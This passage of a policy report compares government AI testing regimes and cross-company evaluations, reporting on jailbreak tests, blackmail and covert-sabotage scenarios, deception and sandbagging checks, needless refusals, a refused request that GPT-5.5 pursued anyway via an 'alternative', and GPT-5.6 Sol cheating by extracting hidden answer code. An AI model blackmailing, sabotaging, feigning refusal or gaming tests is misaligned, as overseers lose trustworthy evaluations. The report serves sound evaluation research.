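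| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% rule is one of the standard's main requirements, while the sample sizes come from an appendix of reference methods. The provider writes the questions. Its main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so the provider can distribute the other 870 of the 2,000 questions as it likes. The bank must cover every language that the service supports, but there is no minimum number of questions per language. If Heron works in 20 languages, 1,900 of the 2,000 questions could be in Chinese and English.

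The 90% rule applies to the model's output before any filter removes or rewrites it, so a provider can't meet it by adding a strict filter to a poor model. In a test of the finished product, however, a good filter would count in Heron's favour.

China tests for both too few refusals and too many. Heron must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content. It must also answer nearly all of the questions in a separate bank on sensitive but permitted subjects, such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. A model that declined every political question would pass the first test and fail the second. This is sound test design, and the other three jurisdictions have no comparable numerical limit on needless refusals.

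Chinese regulators receive the assessment as part of the filing. They publish the names of services that have completed the process, but not their scores. The 2023 rules also oblige providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given that Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

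### What 1,000 answers can show

If reviewers accept 900 of Heron's answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, Heron scores 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points, so Heron's true acceptance rate on such questions is probably between 88% and 92%.

That is precise enough for most purposes. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six, and a model at 91% would fail about one time in eight, but a model at 80% would have almost no chance of passing. (If the bank contains only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, and the margin for the whole bank shrinks to about 1.3 points. Users' questions do not come from the bank, however.)

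Requiring people as well as software to check the answers also guards against lenient automated judges. In Japan's test, one automated judge missed half of the unacceptable answers. With such a judge, a model that gave 19% unacceptable answers would appear to give fewer than 10% and pass the software check, but the human reviewers would still fail it.

The weakness is that every failure counts the same. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. Heron could answer all 25 badly and lose only 2.5 points. It could fail every question on four subjects of that size and still score 90% if it passed all the others. Some risks, including endangering someone's physical or mental health, have a lower minimum of 20 questions. If a risk has only 20, about ten will be in the sample, and failing them all would lower the score by only about one point.

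The sample may also leave out the question that matters most. If only one question in the bank leads Heron to explain how to make a poison gas, a random half of the bank will omit it half the time. If three questions do, the chance of omitting all three is about one in eight. If reviewers find one such answer, Heron loses only a tenth of a point.

Many dangerous requests will not be in the bank. If one risky request in 10,000 produces a disastrous answer, 1,000 randomly chosen risky requests will produce no such answer about 90% of the time.

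Regulators could reduce the problem by failing a model for a single unacceptable answer on any of a short list of grave harms, or by setting a pass mark for each risk. They would then need more questions on each risk. If a model answers all 25 questions on a risk acceptably, that rules out only failure rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. Red-teaming would help more, since it does not rely on a random sample.

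### The United States

Heron's developer does not need federal permission to release it in the United States. The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, this meant that all five major American developers were taking part.

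CAISI mainly tests whether a model can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. Developers often give it a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. Few outside testers get such good conditions. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and no statute obliges Heron's developer to cooperate. CAISI also sets no pass mark. The public may never see the findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

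A separate federal process, which President Trump established on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409*, covers only hacking. The order directs officials to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

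This designation leads the government to ask for up to 30 days with Heron before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", a group of organisations selected for early use. The designation does not mean that Heron has failed. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Cooley contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's published criteria. Heron's developer can count its training operations to see whether it has crossed the EU's threshold, but nobody without clearance can check what the NSA's threshold is.

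US officials have kept both the benchmark and the voluntary framework for these tests from the public. They completed the framework by early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

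The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of Heron's developer.

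On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

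According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If Heron's developer designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with hacking, and the filter blocks 90%, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, even though one request in ten still gets through. The clause on auditors does not specify how much access they receive or guarantee that anyone outside the company will read their reports.

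The accord and CAISI's agreements also cover different companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers working with CAISI in May. Microsoft was one of those five but did not sign the accord. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now, any binding requirement for an outside audit has to come from a state.

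### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would want to examine Heron before its release. It tests whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, and tries to break their safeguards. It shares its findings with the developer and the British government and publishes some of them. It does not approve or reject models, and it has no statutory right to see them. Its access depends on the developer's consent and, recently, also on the attitude of the American government.

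Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the government follows this policy with every new frontier model. The Politico report relies on unnamed sources, and neither company had replied to Kelly before publication. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

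The White House reportedly asked for a delay, not a permanent refusal. But a delay past the release date removes much of the value of early testing, because the developer can no longer fix the model before the public uses it. The institute could still test the public version of Heron, but that version's refusals to answer some requests would hide part of what the model can do.

A British law granting powers like the Commission's would strengthen the institute's position, since Heron's developer could no longer simply decline. But the American request would still stand, so the developer might have to choose between a British fine and displeasing the US government, which is also a large potential customer.

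### Why the rules differ

The requirements differ partly because each government has different decisions to make. If Heron breaks into an old web server in three of ten attempts, its pass rate in China will not change unless the question bank includes a similar task. In the EU, the same result would be evidence about whether the developer had properly managed a systemic risk. In the United States, it might help qualify Heron as a covered frontier model, and in Britain, the institute might press the developer for better safeguards.

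Chinese regulators have to process filings for many services, and a numerical pass mark lets them decide quickly and consistently. The Commission may have to defend a fine, so its regulation covers evidence, deadlines and the company's right to reply. American agencies are not deciding whether to admit Heron to the market. NIST says one aim of CAISI's agreements is to understand "the state of international AI competition", and a government can compare its companies with foreign ones without passing or failing any model.

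Governments also disagree about which answers are harmful, and better measurement cannot settle that disagreement. A user might ask Heron to make the case for multiparty elections in China. A British tester would see nothing wrong with a persuasive reply, but a Chinese reviewer might count it as inciting subversion of state power. The 2024 forerunner of the Chinese standard was National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET, in its introduction to that document, separates risks that other countries widely recognise, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, from rules about Chinese politics and history that are specific to China's censored internet.

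Political priorities can also change within one country. When the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a move away from regulation. Tom's Hardware finds that its main work stayed largely the same, which suggests that a name change is a poor guide to what a government tests.

Language causes differences even where governments share a concern. The Chinese standard requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. A literal English translation would miss English speakers' slang and allusions, and would flag harmless words. Translated prompts caused similar trouble in the joint exercises.

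The systems also differ in what they keep secret. The EU publishes its rules but lets the Commission withhold its questions from the developer. The United States classifies both the hacking benchmark and the threshold. In China, the provider writes the question banks, so it knows every question before the assessment begins. Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train for, but also makes it harder for other governments to find errors in it.

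Finally, some tests take far more expertise and equipment than others. A provider with enough reviewers can put 1,000 questions to almost any chatbot, but few governments have people who can search a model's activations for hidden abilities, or secure computers that can run it without safeguards. Politics can further reduce the number of qualified people available. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days as CAISI's director, and cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. A government that rules out people with such ties will struggle to find others who know frontier models as well.

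### One shared test or several

Heron's developer would prefer to take one test that all four governments accept. Each outside evaluation takes staff time, and each additional team with deep access increases the risk that secrets leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person, but those methods take work too. Mutual recognition would also help countries that cannot run such tests themselves. And if every government used the same test, companies could not choose to cite only the most favorable of several results.

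Governments can recognise each other's test results and still draw their own conclusions from them. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each decides for itself which medicines to approve. The Commission could likewise accept CAISI's logs of a hacking test on Heron and judge for itself whether the developer had done enough.

One reason to keep several methods is that together they can miss fewer flaws than the best single test. If the best available test finds a particular dangerous flaw 80% of the time and all four governments rely on it, they will all miss the flaw 20% of the time. Two different tests that each find it only 60% of the time would both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) if their misses were independent, and four such tests would all miss it only 2.6% of the time. In practice, evaluators share benchmarks, software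 and assumptions, so their misses overlap and the gain is smaller. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each of the four wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, at least one will do so about 19% of the time, again assuming independence.

A single test is also easier to train for. The State Administration for Market Regulation suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. This is a good way to repair known faults, but the standard's rules for question banks do not require the assessment to use different questions. Heron might fail 15% of a 2,000-question bank at first. Its developer could then train it to answer all 2,000 well without improving how it handles unfamiliar questions. The standard requires monthly updates to the bank but sets no minimum number of new questions. If the developer replaced 100 questions, Heron would fail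 about 15 of the new ones but still score more than 99% on the whole bank.

This is the worst case, since safety training usually improves answers to at least some new questions. But if four governments used the same bank of known questions, every developer would have a strong reason to train on it, and none of the governments could tell from the score how much Heron had really improved.

The best compromise is probably a shared procedure with separate questions. Governments could agree on how to record the model version, the filters, the number of attempts and the judge's errors, while each keeps its own secret questions and, if it wants one, its own pass mark. Each could then repeat part of another's test and investigate any large difference in the results, as the institutes did when their arithmetic scores did not match. The network's guide provides a basis for this, though China is not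 a member.

Hacking looks like the most promising place to begin. The EU, the United States and Britain all want to know whether a model can break into computers, and they have few political reasons to disagree about whether an attack worked. But the classified American benchmark tests hacking, and the Commission and the British institute cannot recognise results that American officials will not let them read. The reported request to keep new models from the British institute also came from the office of the US national cyber director.

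## One method applied to several companies

Companies can compare their models without waiting for governments to agree on a test. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. In February 2026 METR, the non-profit evaluator, began a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the models each company was using internally and asked how the company used and monitored them.

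### Two rivals exchange tests

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company also reported results for its own models. All six models were already public, and the testers accessed them through the interface that outside programmers use. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models to avoid interrupting the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models, not finished products such as ChatGPT, which can have further instructions and filters.

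Most of the tests measured propensity. The testers put a model in a difficult, invented situation and recorded whether it lied, broke its instructions or helped with something harmful. Neither company tried to estimate how often such situations arise in real use.

| Test | Tester | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 | Too easy to separate these models |
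| Answering factual questions | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more errors | The models could not search the web |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3: about 4% of conversations; Sonnet 4: under 1% | Claude was the judge |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3: 9%; o4-mini: 1% | Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models |

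These scores are now out of date. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. By September 2026, their newest models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The exchange is still useful as a record of what goes wrong when two companies try to compare models.

### Reading the scores

OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises, such as a translation or a rewording in the past tense. An automated judge scored the answers, and the headline figure covered only the most harmful tenth. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that scoring errors by the judge caused most of this gap. In one case, a prejudiced landlord asked what to tell unwelcome tenants. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 explained how to screen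 all applicants by the same lawful criteria, and the judge marked that as a failure.

Scoring only the worst tenth of answers magnifies such mistakes. Suppose a model resists all 1,200 attempts, but the judge wrongly scores 5% of its answers, or 60, as completely harmful. The model's average score over all attempts would still be 0.95 out of 1. But all 60 mistakes fall among the worst 120 answers, so the headline score drops to about 0.5. Evaluators have good reason to focus on the worst answers, but they need people to read those answers when they do.

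On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers and differed mainly in how often they answered. If one model answers 30 questions in 100 and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right, the second gives 35 more correct answers and 35 more false ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does.

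OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, on 13 tasks designed to elicit deception from an agent. In one, the agent had an impossible programming job, and the test checked whether it claimed to have finished. OpenAI ran each task 100 times and averaged the deception rates. Because one task can dominate the average, OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each model's rate was zero, below 5% or below 50%.

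Anthropic relied heavily on automated testers. In its largest test, a Claude agent played users and simulated computer systems in long conversations with each model, and Claude Opus 4 scored the transcripts. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. o3 often did as well as the Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them when it shouldn't have.

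The report is inconsistent about o4-mini. Its summary groups the model with o3 as being as good as Claude or better, but its detailed results group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes a line from the report's findings that also places o4-mini in the weaker group.

Claude scored its own answers as well as those of competing models. The identity of the model being scored was usually hidden from the judge, but the scores may still have favored a style like Claude's. Since o3 did so well, any such bias was probably too weak to decide the overall result. The choice of test mattered more. When another Claude agent made many short attempts to obtain harmful material from each model, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

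### Tests built around one's own models

OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and Bowman and colleagues also gave precise numerical comparison a low priority. Both companies used their internal tests with few changes, and had developed many of them on their own models.

One OpenAI test checks whether a model keeps to its standing instructions when a user pushes against them. OpenAI's red-teamers found the user messages by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave the same messages to Claude. The Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had expected this, because prompts chosen for breaking one model make that model look worse than others. If two models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts and their failures are unrelated, a team that collects only prompts that break the first will record a failure rate of 100% for it and about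 10% for the second. The real bias was smaller because OpenAI's prompts came from attacks on several models and versions, but it still favored Claude.

OpenAI had also developed almost all of the deception tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. This result is hard to interpret because Claude might have done worse on tasks designed to find its weak points.

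Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenario with Claude's known faults in mind, which put Claude at a disadvantage. But its testing software disadvantaged OpenAI's models, which in many tests had to write their tool requests into the text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's built-in mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues think this complicates the results on deception and self-preservation but makes little difference to those on sycophancy and misuse.

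In a test of covert sabotage, Anthropic did use the built-in mechanism, but its software did not preserve the models' reasoning between turns. That probably hurt o3 and o4-mini most. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage more often, but they were also better at the ordinary work. Bowman and colleagues therefore divided each model's success rate on the hidden harmful task by its success rate on the ordinary one. A model that completes 60% of ordinary tasks and 12% of hidden ones has a ratio of 0.2, as does one that completes 20% and 4%. Most of the difference between the companies' models came from general competence in this set-up.

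Giving every model the same instructions in the same form did not make the comparison fair either. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without revealing answers, then tried to persuade it to reveal them. OpenAI's interface lets programmers put such rules in a separate "developer message". Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI did not use one in the comparison. With a developer message, o3's score rose to above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's to above 0.75. A school choosing between products would want those figures, because it could use a developer message too.

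Anthropic's testers also could not read the private reasoning that OpenAI's models write before answering, so they left out any test that depended on it. A neutral tester can have unequal access too. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the British institute had access to the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5.

### A competitor as the tester

A rival developer has skilled staff, plenty of computing power and tests that the other company has never seen. It also has little commercial reason to overlook a competitor's faults. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, including those on whistleblowing, valuable because they went beyond what OpenAI normally tested.

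Each company had a reason to be polite, because the other was about to publish findings on it. They exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. This was sensible, but it also gave each company a chance to ask for gentler wording, and outsiders can't tell whether either did.

Commercial disputes can also interrupt access. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the reports appeared. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard practice. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but it would still decide which of its competitor's requests counted as safety work.

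Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much coordination. They see more room for growth in publishing tests for others to run, which can let one team test many models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models on the same 904 scenarios and checked its automated scoring against human judges. However, tests of a public model cannot show how its developer uses AI internally.

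### Four companies and one set of questions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents that developers use for their own work could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission, and how hard they would then be to stop.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

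METR tested these models and some public ones. The evidence on capabilities in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report and released it on 19 May.

METR asked whether agents had the means to cause harm, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would leave them an opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have kept them going against a determined effort to shut them down.

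To judge whether agents might try, METR gave little weight to invented scenarios of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic had used on each other. It relied more on incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately and cases in which agents had cheated on its own tests. Incidents from real work are better evidence of how agents behave in that work, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies. If two companies each have 20 incidents, and one detects 16 while the other detects 4, the more watchful company will appear to have four times as many.

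### Assessing a company instead of a model

A test of a model measures how one version behaves under the tester's conditions. The harm that behaviour causes inside a company also depends on what the company lets the model do and how it monitors the model. Suppose two companies run the same model with the same access to their computers, but one reviews suspicious actions within an hour and the other reviews them once a week. Both would get the same score from a test of the model, but a misbehaving agent could continue for much longer at the second company.

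A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so a pre-release test can come too late or not at all. METR instead examined all four companies over the same month, regardless of their release plans. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. But METR cannot assess a company that refuses to take part, because only the company can describe how its staff use and monitor its models.

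An answer about working practices is also harder to check than a test score. Other testers can check a score by sending the same prompts to a public model, but they cannot repeat an interview about how often staff read the alarms. Even METR had to accept some answers without checking them. METR's evidence on monitoring was probably strongest for Anthropic, where one of its researchers had recently tested the monitoring system from inside.

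Company assessments can go out of date quickly too. METR published its assessment nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and a company could have changed its models or monitoring in that time. The models' written reasoning may also become less informative. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design.

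### What the companies could keep out

The common procedure gave METR evidence that was comparable across the four companies in several respects. METR had access to each company's strongest internal models from the same month, with the raw reasoning that Anthropic's testers had lacked in 2025, and it received information on the same subjects from all four. But readers cannot easily use the public report to rank the companies, because METR tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety" and let companies ask it to anonymise facts about them. The report is therefore better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them.

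The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR considers this a meaningful improvement because it had to submit some of its earlier reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and then made only small corrections and additions.

Any company could have left the exercise without public notice before it approved the use of its information. This can bias the published report even if every statement in it is true. Suppose ten companies join and two have poor monitoring. If those two leave, the report will accurately describe eight companies with good monitoring, and nobody outside will know that two are missing.

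The companies could also redact their non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. It says that, except where the report states otherwise, they removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is reassuring about the general finding, but a company's regulator might need to know a fact, such as that the company's monitoring is weak, even if it wouldn't change METR's conclusion about all four companies.

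METR also held back for the sake of its relationships with the companies. It objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its main conclusions. Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, METR has no competing model to sell. But it cannot do this work without the companies' cooperation, while OpenAI can do business without Anthropic's.

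Secrecy also makes successive reports harder to compare. After METR's later report on Anthropic's pace of development, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors speed up. If companies withhold different facts each time, readers cannot tell whether the risk has changed or only the amount of disclosure. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public in future assessments.

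## Short tests before release: OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

Most outside tests take place just before a release, unlike METR's comparison of four companies. The tests of OpenAI's recent models show how the number of days and the kind of access evaluators get limit what they can conclude.

| Model (month of report) | Evaluator | Time | Versions tested | Filters and refusals | Reasoning visible? |
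|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | Outside testers had early checkpoints and launch candidates | Off for some testers | In some runs |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | An early checkpoint and the final one | Not stated | In 81 transcripts |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Biology filters off, but the model still refused | Not stated |
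| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | CAISI and UK AISI | Not stated | A launch checkpoint and a second version | Fewer refusals in the second version | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Apollo Research | Not stated | A near-final checkpoint and an earlier one | Not stated | Implied by the results |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Presumably off in the railfree version | Yes |

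The three-week figure for GPT-5 comes from METR's report, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices, similarly reports that the longest continuous access to GPT-5 lasted more than two weeks and at most three.

The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR had 17 weekdays between receiving its first GPT-5 checkpoint and sharing preliminary results. It had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or about ten weekdays, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, six of them weekdays. These figures are weak evidence of a steady decline, because METR and SecureBio do different work and METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. A long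 window doesn't guarantee a useful test either. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had access to Grok 4 for more than five weeks, but it did not name them, so readers cannot look up what they found.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a diary of its work on this coding model. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and access to a version that displayed its reasoning on 5 November. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI declared it final on 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Except for some results on the early checkpoint, all the results in the published report date from after the warning, so the main findings came from less than half of the two weeks.

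METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR gave the model 170 software tasks, fitted a curve to its successes and failures, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none. Even if METR could recognise every case, 81 clean transcripts would rule out only rates of deliberate underperformance above about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. METR also relied on statements from OpenAI, for example that training had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR did not verify these statements.

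Even this rough measurement was good enough for METR to judge whether OpenAI's models could soon automate AI research or survive on their own outside anyone's control. METR projected a worst-case time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026 and considered even 20 hours too low for either danger, so an error of an hour or two would not have changed its conclusion. A short test has to be much more exact when a model is closer to the danger level.

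### Missed dangers and false alarms

In tests for dangerous abilities, a false negative is a danger that goes undetected, and a false positive is an overestimate of what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access and time reduce both, because evaluators can try more ways of eliciting an ability and rerun doubtful tests.

Refusals are a common cause of false negatives. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Eight days were enough to get clear results from its question banks. On 322 questions about practical virology, the later checkpoint scored 52.0%, refused nothing and outperformed every human expert who had taken the test. But when SecureBio gave the model nine tasks from a protein-design project that could have harmful uses, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.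 OpenAI had switched off the biology filters around the model, but the model's training still made it refuse.

Evaluators can leave refused questions out of the score, but those questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 7 of the other 10 correctly. Its score is 7% if refusals count as failures and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 7% to 97%. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions on dangerous pathogens, so its high score on the remainder is weak evidence of how it would have done on the full set.

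In one task, GPT-5.5 said in every run that it could not help, but it often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A judge that stopped reading at the refusal would have marked these answers as safe.

SecureBio's report is detailed, but the model it tested often refused. OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, which could have resolved much of SecureBio's uncertainty. CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous biological ability over a version of GPT-5 that answered everything, but the public account of this test is only a few sentences long.

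OpenAI's published summary of SecureBio's findings is also slightly more favourable than SecureBio's own report. According to the summary, GPT-5.5 had stronger protections against giving actionable help than OpenAI's previous leading model. SecureBio wrote that the model's behaviour was consistent with that of earlier models such as GPT-5.4, and that rewording a request could weaken its refusals. The two texts may draw on different drafts.

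Testers can also miss an ability if they run too few attempts. UK AISI had GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, all ten attempts would fail 35% of the time. UK AISI also found that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

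Short testing periods also make it harder to check fixes. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked across harmful cybersecurity requests on the version it tested. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration before launch.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates both kinds of error. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

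| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so counting the attempts as failures may underestimate it. Counting them as successes probably overestimates it, because finding a flaw in a test is a different skill from doing the work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the result only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

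METR considered none of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The outside evaluation therefore depended partly on the developer's own results. With more time, METR could perhaps have closed the loopholes in its tasks and run them again.

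### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to use both. The middle level, "grey-box" access, gives the evaluator some but not all of the model's internal information.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What this can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers, raw reasoning, several checkpoints, a version that does not refuse, and control of the filters; basic information about training and safeguards; at least 20 working days | Obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks; whether a low score comes from refusals | Rare failures, hidden triggers and abilities that prompts do not bring out |
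| AL2, grey-box | Also token probabilities, further training on the evaluator's own data and the filters' verdicts; the company's test methods; at least 20 working days | Abilities that further training brings out; weak points in the filters; more exact failure rates | Internal signs of deception |
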